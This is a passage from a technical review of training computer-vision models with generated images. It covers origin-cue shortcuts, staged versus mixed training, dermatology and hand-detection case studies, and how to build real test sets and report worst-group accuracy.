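Dushenev and colleagues got better results from very few examples. They fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev, a recent open generator, on about 50 real images of a rare class and generated about 1,000 more. Adding four generated images per real one raised the F1 score for finding a disease in chest X-rays from 0.193 to 0.686. Adding twenty per real image raised it only to 0.537.

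These numbers exaggerate the improvement. F1 depends on the threshold above which the classifier reports a disease. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the classifier ranks the images regardless of the threshold, fell from 0.846 to 0.677 at the same four-to-one ratio. The original classifier ranked the X-rays well but reported only 13% of the cases, so lowering its threshold might have achieved much of the gain in F1 without any generated images. For cracks in magnetic tiles, F1 rose from 0.051 to 0.296 and the area under the curve rose from 0.141 to 0.313, which is better evidence that the images themselves helped.

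Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real Data*, explain why more generated images can eventually hurt. With few real images, a model learns accidental features of its sample. Generated images reduce this error but pull the model towards the generator's own mistakes. For a type of regression that they could analyse exactly, the best number of generated examples M grows as

M ∝ (1 + σ²/D)^a × N^b,

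where N is the number of real examples, σ² the noise in their labels, and D a measure of the mismatch between the generator and reality. The exponents depend on how quickly fine detail fades in the kind of function the model can learn. At the value that the researchers used for an illustration, a is about 0.24 and b about 0.76.

With ten times as many real examples, the best number of generated ones is only 5.7 times as large, so generated examples should make up a smaller share of the data. If the generator matched reality perfectly, D would be zero and there would be no limit on how many generated examples to add. In an experiment on brain scans, adding generated images first lowered the error and then raised it, and the best ratio was about two generated images per real one.

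Shidani and colleagues recommend one to two generated images per real one as a rule of thumb. Their formula is hard to use for anything more precise. It predicted a ratio of 1.96 for the brain scans with the original pixel values, but 0.12 after they rescaled the images to unit variance, which doesn't change what the pictures show. The theory minimises average error, so a developer who wants to remove a correlation may need more generated images of one particular combination than it suggests.

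### Whether newer generators offer more variety

Newer generators produce more convincing pictures, but not necessarily more varied ones. Developers often finish training a generator on images chosen for quality, as they did when they made versions 1.3 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion from version 1.1. Geng and colleagues note that this improves the images but may make the model forget part of its original training data. They tested all three versions, and none matched retrieved photographs.

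The trauma study found a similar problem with a much more recent model, gpt-image-1.5. Zhang and colleagues wrote 2,000 different prompts for it, varying age, gender and background, but its pictures were still about as uniform as those from DreamBooth. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator's age, because they couldn't fine-tune the OpenAI model on their photographs as they did the others. Dushenev and colleagues got good results with FLUX.2-dev, but they didn't test an older generator on the same images, so their results don't isolate that effect either. A fair test would use the same prompts, real examples and classifier for both generations of model. Without one, a developer has no good reason to assume that a newer generator will need less checking.

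### Darker skin in dermatology

Generated images could add variety to dermatology collections, many of which contain few photographs of dark skin. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which images from diffusion models improved skin disease classification and made it more robust across demographic groups. A hospital study published in 2026 shows what such images can achieve and how hard their effect is to measure.

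Bellatreccia, Calegari and colleagues, in *AI-Based Skin Disease Diagnosis with Non-Dermoscopic Images*, used 8,000 ordinary photographs of 273 children with nine skin conditions. For any one condition, at most four or five of the children had dark skin. Only three conditions had enough examples to fine-tune a generator, which the researchers did with DreamBooth and 14 to 29 images for each condition and skin tone. They added the generated images only to the training set. In the most cautious of three versions, they added just enough to match the least common of the four lighter tones. These are the accuracies on real images:

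| Skin tone | Without generated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| Brown | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| Tan | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Intermediate | 89.8% | 91.1% |
| Light | 89.5% | 89.7% |
| Very light | 91.6% | 90.2% |

Accuracy on dark skin rose by 1.7 percentage points, but there had been hardly any gap to close. Results for individual conditions were less consistent. For the darker tones combined, accuracy rose from 93.7% to 96.4% for viral rashes and from 82.7% to 83.9% for scabies, but fell from 88.6% to 87.0% for the third condition with generated images. Accuracy also changed by about four points, up or down, for two conditions without generated images, so much of the variation may be due to chance.

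The researchers also compared the rates of correct and false detections for darker and lighter skin, using a ratio that is 1 when the groups are equal. The ratio rose from 0.65 to 0.76, still below the 0.8 they considered fair. This is a larger improvement than you would expect from the accuracies, but it depends on the same test images.

Those test images are a weak basis for either conclusion. The researchers cut each photograph into small patches and divided them at random, so patches from the same child could appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier can then score well by recognising a child's skin. The researchers knew this but had too few children with dark skin to separate the sets by patient. The skin-tone labels, based on the typology angle, were also unreliable, and some "dark" patches may show lighter skin in shadow.

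It is still unclear whether the disease looks right on the generated skin. Doctors helped choose the real examples, but only computer scientists reviewed the generated images, and the team leaves a check by dermatologists for later. A rash that is red on light skin can look purple or brown on dark skin. If a generator darkens the skin but keeps the rash red, the image can look convincing and still teach the classifier a sign that real patients with dark skin may not show.

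Bellatreccia and colleagues also consider recolouring photographs of light-skinned patients to get enough images to separate the sets by patient. They warn that the disease can look different on different skin. Darkening the skin leaves the label and the evidence for it intact when the task is detecting hands, but in dermatology it can alter the signs of disease that the classifier should recognise.

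### The criticism of diversity-washing

*Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) warns of "diversity-washing", in which a developer adds synthetic images to answer criticism that a dataset is unrepresentative, but fixes the problem only superficially. The dataset then appears balanced, and people may trust a system that still fails for some groups.

One of Whitney and Norman's examples is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which contains 100,000 faces rendered from 511 scans of real people, of whom only 30 were Black men. A program can change the hair, expression and clothing on these scans, but it can't add facial shapes that nobody scanned. Whitney and Norman call this statistical diversity without representational diversity. They also tried a commercial tool for making synthetic faces and set it to choose race at random. Most of the faces were white, and the software lacked options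 for several groups, including Asian people and Black women, although the result looked diverse at first.

Both examples concern rendered faces, but the argument also applies to text-to-image models. In the dermatology study, even thousands of generated patches of dark skin would derive from a handful of children and whatever the generator had already learned about skin. Those images can't show how a disease looks in people whose skin neither source represents.

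Researchers who use generated images say that real ones often don't exist yet or can't be shared. Whitney and Norman acknowledge this need, and Norman himself had used synthetic faces to evaluate face recognition because suitable real data were unavailable. Bellatreccia and colleagues present their images as a way to reduce bias when few patients are available. They say their results don't show that the classifier is ready for clinical use, and they ask for tests on other, more diverse groups of patients. Geng and colleagues found retrieved photographs better for training, but still see a use for generated images where privacy rules prevent access to the originals.

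The two positions conflict less if one separates training from evidence about people. Hi5, the hand dataset with six skin tones on two hand models, can help stop a network from using skin tone as a cue, because that doesn't require the tones to come from different people. But it can't show that the network works for the range of hands in any population. Developers can make this distinction clear by reporting the number of different people, as well as the number of images, for each skin tone.

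## Mixing real and synthetic images

Developers who have real photographs rarely have them in the right proportions. A collection may contain thousands of bare hands and only a few gloved ones. Generating the missing gloved hands can create a new shortcut, because networks can often distinguish synthetic images from photographs. An origin cue is a trace of whether an image is real or synthetic that a model can use to guess the label. If the gloved hands come from a generator and the images without hands come from a camera, a model can get the gloved hands right by recognising the generator.

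### A balanced dataset with a new shortcut

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, in *From Fake to Real* (2024), showed how shortcut learning happens when a developer uses synthetic images to balance a real dataset. One of their examples is a model trained to detect smiles.

Suppose the real images show 900 smiling men, 100 smiling women, 100 unsmiling men and 900 unsmiling women (the numbers are constructed). The rule "men smile and women don't" is right for 90% of them. To remove this correlation, the developer generates 800 smiling women and 800 unsmiling men, which brings every group to 900:

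| Group | Real | Synthetic | Correct under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling men | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Smiling women | 100 | 800 | 800 |
| Unsmiling men | 100 | 800 | 800 |
| Unsmiling women | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,600 | 3,400 |

Half of the men and half of the women now smile, as do half of the people in the real images and half of those in the synthetic ones. Neither gender nor origin alone therefore predicts the label, but the two together do. The rule "in real images men smile, in synthetic images women smile" is right for 3,400 of the 3,600 images, or 94.4%. On real images with equal numbers in each group, its accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

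The developer has replaced a shortcut that scored 90% with one that scores 94.4%. The new rule is harder to learn, because a network has to detect both gender and origin and combine them, but a smaller share of the images contradicts it (200 out of 3,600 instead of 200 out of 2,000). Checking one factor at a time would find nothing wrong with this dataset, so the developer has to test origin together with each of the other factors.

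Another common approach is to add a synthetic dataset that is balanced on its own, here with 400 images of each group, so that gender does not predict smiling in the synthetic images. A model can still classify real faces by gender and synthetic faces by the mouth, which again gives 94.4% accuracy in training and 50% on balanced real images.

Qraitem and colleagues proved that no choice of added images avoids the problem completely. Adding images doesn't change the real ones, among which 90% of the men and 10% of the women smile. These two shares can't both equal the share of smiles in the whole dataset, so gender, combined with whether an image is real or synthetic, always carries some information about the label. Whether a network can use that information depends on how well it can tell real images from synthetic ones.

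In the theorem, every image counts once, so a developer can get around it by weighting the real images differently. If each of the 200 real images in the small groups counts nine times, every real group has a weight of 900. If the developer then adds 400 synthetic images of each group, gender and origin together predict the smile only half the time. The same weights would not repair the dataset in the table, where every synthetic woman smiles. They also give 200 photographs half of the real images' total weight, and a large network may memorise those 200.

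### When a whole class comes from a generator

A model learns the shortcut more easily when an image's origin, real or synthetic, is enough to predict its label. This happens when a developer generates images for only one class, which Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026) describe in *Data Safety* as common where images of a particular disease are extremely scarce.

Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Simplicity*, tested the effect on ultrasound images of the heart. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish views that show two chambers from views that show four. The training set had 400 images of each view, and they varied how many of these came from a diffusion model. The test set contained 100 real and 100 synthetic images of each view.

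In the extreme case, every two-chamber training image was real and every four-chamber one was synthetic. The network did well on test images with the same pairing, but its accuracy was close to zero on real four-chamber and synthetic two-chamber images. It had learned to recognise whether an image was real or synthetic. In a hospital, where all images are real, it would have missed almost every four-chamber view. When about half the images of each view were synthetic, accuracy was stable across all four combinations of view and origin.

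A small network trained to tell handwritten twos from fours failed in the same way, but its accuracy fell more gradually as origin and label became more closely linked. Babu and colleagues suspect that the ultrasound task is more complex and so makes a network rely more on the simple cue. This is the simplicity bias described earlier, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the digit network had 15 times as many training images and a different design.

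Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl, in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data* (2024), met the problem in an industrial task. The company Authentic Vision makes security labels that show a grid pattern once someone has peeled them off, and a network has to find this pattern in scans from customers' phones. The researchers had about 240,000 real training scans of intact labels and 20,000 with the pattern. They trained two kinds of generator, a GAN and a diffusion model, and used 50,000 generated scans per class. These are the accuracies on real test scans, averaged over five runs:

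| Intact labels in training | Grid patterns in training | Intact labels recognised | Grid patterns recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99% | 84% |
| GAN | Real | 12% | 98% |
| Diffusion model | Real | 42% | 96% |
| GAN | GAN | 99% | 69% |
| Diffusion model | Diffusion model | 88% | 73% |

Replacing one class with synthetic images was much worse than replacing both, although it kept more real images. The direction of the errors is also consistent with the network using an image's origin, real or synthetic, as a cue. All the real training images showed the grid pattern, and the network then classified most real test scans as showing it, or nearly all of them when the GAN images were larger.

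The diffusion model's images were more realistic by the Fréchet inception distance, and the network trained with them failed less severely. Wimmer and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 76% for that network, although 42% and 96% average to 69%. Both 76% and 69% are far below the 91% of the network trained on real scans.

### Where the traces come from

To see the traces, Wimmer and colleagues compared how strong patterns of each size and direction were in 5,000 synthetic and 5,000 real scans. The GAN's images had a regular grid of extra-strong frequencies, a known side effect of how such networks enlarge images step by step. The diffusion model left other repeating patterns. Because the researchers had trained a separate generator for each class, each class also had its own pattern. Even a fully synthetic dataset can therefore contain a similar cue, so a single generator for all classes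 is safer.

Some traces may come from the processing rather than the generator. The researchers shrank the GAN's 256-pixel-wide images to the size of the real scans, which did not go through this step. A developer can rule out such differences by resizing and compressing real and synthetic images in the same way.

The researchers also tried to remove the traces with two methods from deepfake detection. Subtracting the average difference between synthetic and real spectra raised the share of intact labels recognised in the GAN experiment from 12% to 20%, while cutting off the frequency peaks lowered it to 3%. The traces remained after both methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether successful removal would help. The results reported for the diffusion model with one real and one generated class are identical to the GAN's in every digit, which may be a copying error.

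Classifiers can still tell generated images from photographs, even though generators have improved. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, used 32,200 images that four recent generators had made as counterparts to ImageNet photographs. They deliberately built a classifier that answered correctly on the generated images and wrongly on the photographs. Its error rates were at most 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the photographs, which is possible only if it could tell the two kinds apart almost every time.

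In networks with ordinary training, by contrast, errors on synthetic and real images tended to rise and fall together. A network can use the trace, but it is unlikely to learn to do so unless the trace helps predict the label, as it does when a developer fills the gaps in one class with synthetic images.

The same paper gives a theoretical reason why, as noted earlier, more test images of the same kind do not help. If the generator never produces some kinds of real image, a classifier can misclassify all of them and still be nearly perfect on synthetic images. Odunlami and colleagues give a guarantee only for models whose output changes gradually as the image changes, and it depends on how likely a real image is to lie far from every synthetic one.

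### Synthetic images first, real ones second

One way to keep an image's origin from predicting its label is to train on real and synthetic images separately. Qraitem and colleagues proposed training a network first on a balanced synthetic dataset and then on the real images. All images within each stage have the same origin, so origin can't help the network predict the label.

They tested this on two sets of faces and on SpuCo Animals, a dataset in which the background suggests the class. Most big dogs are outdoors and most small dogs indoors, and the land and water birds mostly appear in matching surroundings. The researchers removed images until between 95% and 99.9% of each class had its usual background. They generated the synthetic images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that named only a class and a background. These are the results on real animal pictures, averaged over the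 strengths of the correlation:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Mixed, balanced synthetic set added | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Mixed, gaps filled | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

In the last two rows, the worst group did 13 points better when the real images came last. The averages are nearly the same, so a developer who looked only at them would miss the effect of the order of the stages. Qraitem and colleagues think that training on the synthetic images last fits the network too closely to them.

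The networks trained on the two mixed datasets also performed differently on synthetic test images. The one trained with a balanced synthetic set added had a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on synthetic images, compared with 48.9% on real ones. It would show such a gap if it classified real images by the background and synthetic ones by the animal, though a general difference between the two kinds of image would also widen the gap. The staged network did better than both mixed-data networks on synthetic images too, at 89.2%.

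Another experiment, on smiles and gender in celebrity photographs, separated the effect of balancing the synthetic images from the effect of extra training. Worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images, 69.6% when the synthetic images in the first stage had the same skew as the real ones, and 82.3% when they were balanced. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from adding images, and the rest from balancing them.

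In staged training, a network can relearn the shortcut that the first stage discouraged, because the second stage uses the skewed real images. Qraitem and colleagues therefore also tried established methods against spurious correlations in the second stage, such as drawing images from rare groups more often. Staging alone reached an average worst-group accuracy of 70.3% across the three datasets, and adding these methods raised it by about three points.

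The same methods helped mixed training much more. They raised the result of adding a balanced set from 52.6% to as much as 69.0%, almost the level of staging alone. A developer who knows the group of every image can therefore get most of the benefit without separate stages. Staging has the advantage of working reasonably well even without such corrections to the real data, although the developer still has to know which groups to generate. Qraitem and colleagues note that staging also depends on a generator that can draw all of these groups, because one that leaves out part of a prompt could skew the first stage.

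### Penalising the use of edited pixels

A program that edits a photograph can record which pixels it changed. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) use this record to train a network not to rely on irrelevant parts of an image. In their image-editing experiments, the generator changes the background but not the object, so the changed pixels should not influence the network's answer.

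For each pixel, the method computes the gradient of the score for the correct class, which measures how much that score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Training then minimises

classification loss + α × sum of squared gradients over the pixels outside the object,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The program finds the edited pixels by comparing the images before and after editing, so nobody has to draw an outline by hand.

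The two-feature model from the first section shows how this works if the larger feature is the background instead of skin colour. The gradient of the score with respect to the background is the background's weight u, so the penalty is αu². With α = 0.1 and the same step size as before, the penalty eventually pulls u back towards zero while the shape weight v keeps growing. After about 140 steps, the model correctly classifies images where background and shape disagree, although the training data contain no such images.

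In image classification, Nagano and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs with one that also had edited ones, and then added the penalty:

| Dataset | Original images | With edited images | With the penalty as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.2% | 71.4% | 80.7% |
| iWildCam (wild animals) | 75.0% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 70.8% | 71.7% | 72.0% |

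The penalty helped most on Waterbirds, where birds were deliberately matched to backgrounds, and hardly at all on CUB. One would expect this if the penalty works by reducing reliance on the background. The figures are overall accuracies, so they don't show how much the worst group gained.

The location of the penalty matters. In a related task, locating birds with a network trained without outlines, accuracy was 65.1% with the correct mask, 61.1% with a penalty on the whole image and 60.5% with a random mask. Rough masks were good enough in the classification task, where making the object's area up to 30% too large or too small lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This tolerance is useful because many of the automatic masks included bits of background or traces of the editing.

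The method suits a hand detector if the generator replaces the room around the hand. If the generator paints a glove onto the hand, the detector needs the edited pixels, and penalising it for using them would teach it to ignore gloves. The method also doesn't prevent the detector from relying on traces the generator leaves on the hand itself.

### Gloves, jewellery and tattoos at a saw

*Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (Bhardwaj, Vock and Steckhan, 2026), a study from Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, edited the hands in its images. The goal was to build a detector for when an operator's hand enters the danger zone of a saw. Public hand datasets mostly show bare hands, but workers at such machines often wear gloves, which hide the skin, creases and fingernails that detectors tend to use.

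The photographs came from a fixed camera at one saw, with 6,507 for training, 2,085 for choosing the best version of each detector and 3,591 for testing. The hands were bare or gloved, with no jewellery or tattoos. For each training and test photograph, a program found the hands, and FLUX.2 [klein], an image generator, repainted them with gloves, jewellery or tattoos. The rest of the picture was meant to stay the same, and each edited image kept the hand positions marked in the original.

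Bhardwaj and colleagues trained YOLOv8n, a small object detector, in four ways. They repeated each training with three random seeds. Two further experiments tested the detector trained on real images on unfamiliar hands and compared the gaps between all the results. The measure was mean average precision, which is high only if a detector finds most hands and raises few false alarms. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and the correct box is at least 50% of the area they cover together. The 1,000 images with real gloves are part of the real test set:

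| Training images | Maximum epochs | All real test images | Real gloves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 75 | 0.867 | 0.740 |
| Synthetic only | 75 | 0.715 | – |
| Real and synthetic, then real | 225 + 20 | 0.954 | 0.921 |
| Real, then both, then real gloves | 75 + 75 + 30 | 0.922 | 0.862 |

The detector trained only on synthetic images scored 0.152 lower than the one trained on real images, a significant difference across three seeds (p = 0.003). Training on a mix of real and synthetic images, then on real images, gave the best scores, with gains of 0.087 on all real images and 0.181 on gloves.

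Neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.071 and p = 0.087). With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.02 to 0.19 on all real images and from about −0.06 to 0.43 on gloves. The measured gains are large, but the data are also compatible with a slight loss.

The training schedules are a more serious problem. The best detector trained for up to 245 epochs, 225 of them on twice as many images, so it could have processed about six times as many images, counting repeats, as the detector trained only on real ones. The study has no detector trained only on real photographs for as long and with the same final stage at a lower learning rate. Part of the gain may therefore come from longer training, and the results cannot show how much.

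The real training set also contained 911 images with gloves, 14% of the total. The study therefore measures what edited images add to a modest number of real gloved hands, and a developer without any might get a different result. The images used to choose the best version of each detector showed only bare hands, so they were a poor guide to performance on gloves.

The edited images were a misleading test of how the detector would do on real gloves. The detector trained on real photographs scored 0.394 on the synthetic test set, a drop of 0.473, compared with a drop of 0.127 on real gloves. The edited images also showed jewellery and tattoos, and the generator may have changed the position of some fingers.

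Mixed training did little to make the boxes more precise. On a stricter score that also requires larger overlaps, the detector trained on real images scored 0.312 on real gloves, the two-stage detector about 0.32 and the three-stage detector about 0.37. All three scored around 0.62 on the full real test set. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect that closing this gap will take better synthetic images rather than another training schedule. This limit is relevant for a saw, where a few centimetres can matter.

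No experiment tested which cue the detectors used. The drop on real gloves could mean that they relied on skin colour, or on knuckles and fingernails. They may also have used an origin cue. The generator repainted only the hands, so its traces were always on or next to a hand, and a detector could use those traces to find hands. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that the editing left a "machine-detectable signature", but they didn't test whether any detector used it.

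This cue can have had only a limited effect. The detector trained only on edited images reached 0.715 on photographs, which contain no such traces, so it must have learned something about hands. Half the images in the mixed stage were unedited, and the final stage used only real ones. A developer could weaken the cue further by using the same generator to repaint patches of the table or the wood, so that its traces no longer mark the position of a hand.

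### Choosing between mixing, staging and replacing

The choice depends mainly on which real images the developer has. If the developer has none, or needs them all for testing, the training set has to be fully synthetic. All classes should then come from the same generator and go through the same processing. Training only on synthetic images usually lowers accuracy, as in the saw and security-label examples, but how much depends on the generator. Paxton and colleagues trained networks on two synthetic versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave clearly worse results on real photographs in many classes, and the networks often misclassified frogs as birds or cats. Images from EDM, another diffusion model, gave results close to those of real training images.

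If the real images are few but already balanced, mixing is the simplest choice. The developer should add the same proportion of synthetic images to every combination of label and nuisance factor, so that whether an image is real or synthetic doesn't predict either one. The main benefit is needing fewer real images. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), classifiers trained with added synthetic images came close to the best accuracy achieved with real images alone, while using 13% to 40% fewer real images.

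A real dataset with a strong correlation is the difficult case, and also the one where developers are most tempted to generate only the missing group. Staging is a reasonable first choice here if the generator can produce every group. Mixing can do almost as well if the developer knows the groups and gives the rare real images more weight. Replacing a single class is the one option to avoid, because it did worse than replacing everything in the security-label experiment and made the ultrasound network almost useless on one of the two views.

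For a hand detector with photographs of thousands of bare hands and 50 gloved ones, this suggests generating equally varied images of bare hands, gloved hands and scenes without hands, training on those first, and finishing on the photographs, with gloved hands sampled more often. Some of the 50 gloved hands must be kept out of training for testing. The developer should also train a version on real and synthetic images mixed together, for the same length of time, and compare the two on real gloved hands. The comparison matters because most of the evidence for training in stages comes from images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the saw study did not compare its schedules with plain mixing.

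## Testing on real images

The most direct way to find out whether a model has learned a shortcut from synthetic images is to test it on real images that were not used in training. This works only if the link between cue and label is absent from the test images, so choosing them takes as much care as designing the training set. Developers with few photographs often measure progress on synthetic images instead, and the resulting score can differ greatly from the model's performance in use.

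### How far apart the two scores can be

Almeida, Vicente and Bernardino (2021), in *Where is my hand?*, trained a network to mark the hand of a humanoid robot in pictures from the robot's own cameras. They rendered about 1,000 images with random poses, backgrounds and objects, and held back 20% for validation. The overlap between the predicted and correct outlines was 82.0% on the synthetic validation images and, for the final version of the network, 56.3% on a real test set.

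Those two figures exaggerate the effect of going from synthetic to real images, because every scene in the test set was heavily cluttered. On a mixture of real images with plain, moderately cluttered and heavily cluttered backgrounds, the network scored 63.4%. A fairer estimate of the gap is therefore about 19 points rather than 26, but it is uncertain because each real set contained only 20 to 30 images.

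Grading the real images by clutter helped the researchers find the causes of the network's errors. After training on renders of a hand alone against plain colours, the network found 94% of the real hand's area in front of a plain background, but only 33% of the area it marked was hand, because it also marked the arm. Adding the arm to the renders raised this precision to 97% on plain backgrounds. Precision was still only 24% and 22% on the two cluttered sets, which revealed a separate fault in the rendered backgrounds.

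A synthetic test can also be too pessimistic. In the saw study, the test on edited images overstated the real loss on gloves by a factor of 3.7.

### Choosing the final model

Developers use validation scores to decide when to stop training and which version of a model to keep. If the validation images are synthetic, the scores can favour a version that relies on a shortcut. Suppose one version of the hand detector relies on skin colour and scores 100% on renders. Another recognises shape but misses a few half-hidden hands, so it scores 98%. On real images, the colour version scores 62.5% and the shape version 90% (invented numbers). A developer who goes by the synthetic score keeps the colour version, because it makes mistakes only on kinds of images that are missing from the validation set.

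Almeida and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they compared four ways of starting the training. Each copied some parts of the network from a version trained on photographs. The backbone extracts features, the proposal stage suggests where an object might be, and the classification stage names and outlines it:

| Parts copied | Synthetic validation | Real validation |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 77.5% | 54.4% |
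| Backbone and proposal stage | 84.8% | 58.2% |
| Backbone and classification stage | 84.5% | 50.8% |
| All three | 82.0% | 63.4% |

Choosing by the synthetic score would have lowered the score on real images by 5.2 points. With fewer than 100 real images, the exact order may be partly due to chance.

Detectors that score the same on synthetic images can also perform differently on real ones. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) compared detectors of industrial parts trained on renders with either random or manually chosen textures. Both reached a mean average precision of 99.3 on their own synthetic validation images, but they scored 95.1 and 92.5, respectively, on real images. On a stricter score, which requires closer overlap, the detector that did better on real images also led on synthetic ones (97.2 against 96.3), though both scored 14 to 16 points lower on real images.

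Validation on synthetic images can still help in choosing a model. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) found that choosing a model by its results on realistic renders beat a random choice 72% of the time. Much simpler renders did slightly better, at 78%. These models had to represent factors such as an object's colour and shape separately, so the percentages may not apply to detectors.

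Even a small validation set of real images can reveal a severe shortcut. With 40 real images in the same proportions as in use, the shape version from the example (90% accurate) would outscore the colour version (62.5%) more than 99% of the time, if their errors are independent. But 40 images are too few to choose reliably between two good models with similar accuracy. A 92% accurate model would outscore a 90% accurate one only about 60% of the time.

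Developers can't also use the validation images for the final score. If a developer uses 100 real images to compare ten versions whose true accuracy is 90%, the best will score about 94% on average through luck alone. The final version therefore needs a separate test set, as Almeida and colleagues had. Developers may also want some of the real images for training, which leaves fewer for testing. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, adding five real images to 4,000 renders raised both detectors above 98 on real images.

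### Building the real test set

The test set should cover every combination of label and suspected cue. For skin colour in a hand detector, that means four kinds of image:

| | Skin colour in the image | No skin colour in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | Bare hands in light, medium and dark tones | Hands in gloves of other colours |
| No hand | Faces, bare forearms, wood, leather | Metal tools, an empty grey bench |

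A model that relies on skin colour fails in the top right and bottom left cells. Few ordinary photographs belong in these cells, so the developer usually has to stage some of the scenes. The same rooms should appear in all four cells, because if every gloved hand is photographed in a workshop and every bare one in a kitchen, the model can tell them apart by the room.

Adding three levels of lighting and five backgrounds would multiply the number of cells by fifteen. A developer can cover every combination of only the factors most likely to become shortcuts, such as those that predicted the label in the dataset check, and let the other factors vary at random.

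The test photographs must also be separate from anything that shaped the synthetic images. That includes photographs used as backgrounds or skin textures, captioned for prompts, or used to fine-tune a generator. Text-to-image models are trained on billions of web images, so a test photograph from the web may have been among them. The generator could then reproduce details of that photograph in the synthetic training images and inflate the test score. New photographs taken with the camera the product will use avoid this problem and also match the images the product will receive.

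Splitting the images by person and place also matters. In the dermatology study, patches of skin from the same child could appear in both the training and test sets. In images of hands, the same person's ring or workbench could also appear in both.

### Worst-group accuracy and sample size

Let g stand for a group of test images, such as gloved hands. Then

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all g of (correct answers in g / images in g).

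The smallest groups limit how much this number can show. Suppose the detector is right on 18 of 20 dark hands. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval stays within bounds:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the centre is 0.836 and the half-width is 0.137, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. With twenty times as many images and 360 of the 400 correct, the interval runs from about 87% to 93%, which is roughly four and a half times narrower.

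The lowest group score on a test tends to understate a model's true worst-group accuracy. If a model is 90% accurate on each of ten groups and the test has 20 images per group, the worst group will score about 79% on average, because at least one of the ten is likely to score low by chance. With 400 images per group, the worst group will score about 88%. Developers should therefore report each group's size and confidence interval alongside the minimum, and be wary of comparing worst-group scores from tests with different numbers of groups.

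These calculations assume independent images. If 400 photographs show 20 people 20 times each, and errors on the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the set gives about as much information as 83 independent photographs. The interval for 90% accuracy then widens to about 82% to 95%. Adding people narrows the interval more than adding pictures of each person.

### Models trained only on generated images

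Overall accuracy on real images still leaves open which conditions make a model fail. Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, examined this for "synthetic clones", which are models trained only on generated images. They compared them with models trained on photographs:

| Model and training images | Ordinary accuracy | Retained after corruption | Retained in unusual settings | Points lost to a wrong background |
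|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, real | 80.1% | 66.1% | 38.7% | 5.7 |
| ResNet-50, generated | 42.9% | 33.5% | 44.5% | 8.5 |
| ViT-B, real | 76.8% | 69.7% | 49.7% | 7.9 |
| ViT-B, generated | 51.0% | 49.8% | 50.3% | 5.4 |
| CLIP, real | 68.3% | 66.8% | 63.1% | 5.9 |
| CLIP, generated | 55.1% | 42.6% | 54.4% | 5.3 |

The corruption test added defects such as noise, blur and heavy compression to real photographs. The table gives accuracy on the corrupted images as a share of accuracy on clean ones. Every clone retained a smaller share than its counterpart. Singh and colleagues suggest that real photographs already contain such defects, while generated ones mostly don't. A hand detector trained on clean images could therefore fail on a cheap or dirty camera even if it hasn't learned a skin-colour shortcut.

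The test of unusual settings used photographs with two uncommon conditions of place, weather or time of day, and again measured the share of accuracy retained. The ResNet-50 clone retained more than its counterpart, perhaps because the prompts for its training images had placed each category in many random scenes. The CLIP clone retained less than the CLIP model trained on photographs.

For the background test, the researchers used pictures of objects cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds. The last column compares a background from the object's own class with one from a different class. With the wrong background, the ResNet-50 clone's accuracy fell from 44.4% to 35.8%, so it lost about a fifth of its correct answers, compared with about 7% for the ResNet-50 trained on photographs. Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the clones are on a par with models trained on real images is therefore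 too favourable to the ResNet-50 clone.

The comparison has other limits. The ViT-B clone learned from 16 million generated images, while its counterpart learned from 1.2 million real ones. Training method also matters, because MAE, which was trained on photographs, retained only 51.0% after corruption. Better generators may have narrowed the gaps since, but the 2026 parts detectors, which were trained on rendered images, still had a large gap on the stricter score.

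Adding real images to the training data largely solved the corruption problem for CLIP. With 371 million training images in total, CLIP retained 52% of its accuracy whether all the images were real or some were generated, but only 31% when all were generated. Varying the prompts also helped. A ViT-B trained on images generated from 80 prompt templates, such as "high-quality photo of" followed by the category name, retained 54%, compared with 42% when the prompt was the category name alone.

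### When the model receives generated images

Some models also have to handle generated images in use. Online platforms, for example, run safety classifiers on both photographs and AI-made pictures. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, collected about 10,000 images of both kinds, labelled them as safe or unsafe by hand, and tested eight classifiers. These are the F1 scores of five of them:

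| Classifier | Training images | Real images | Generated images |
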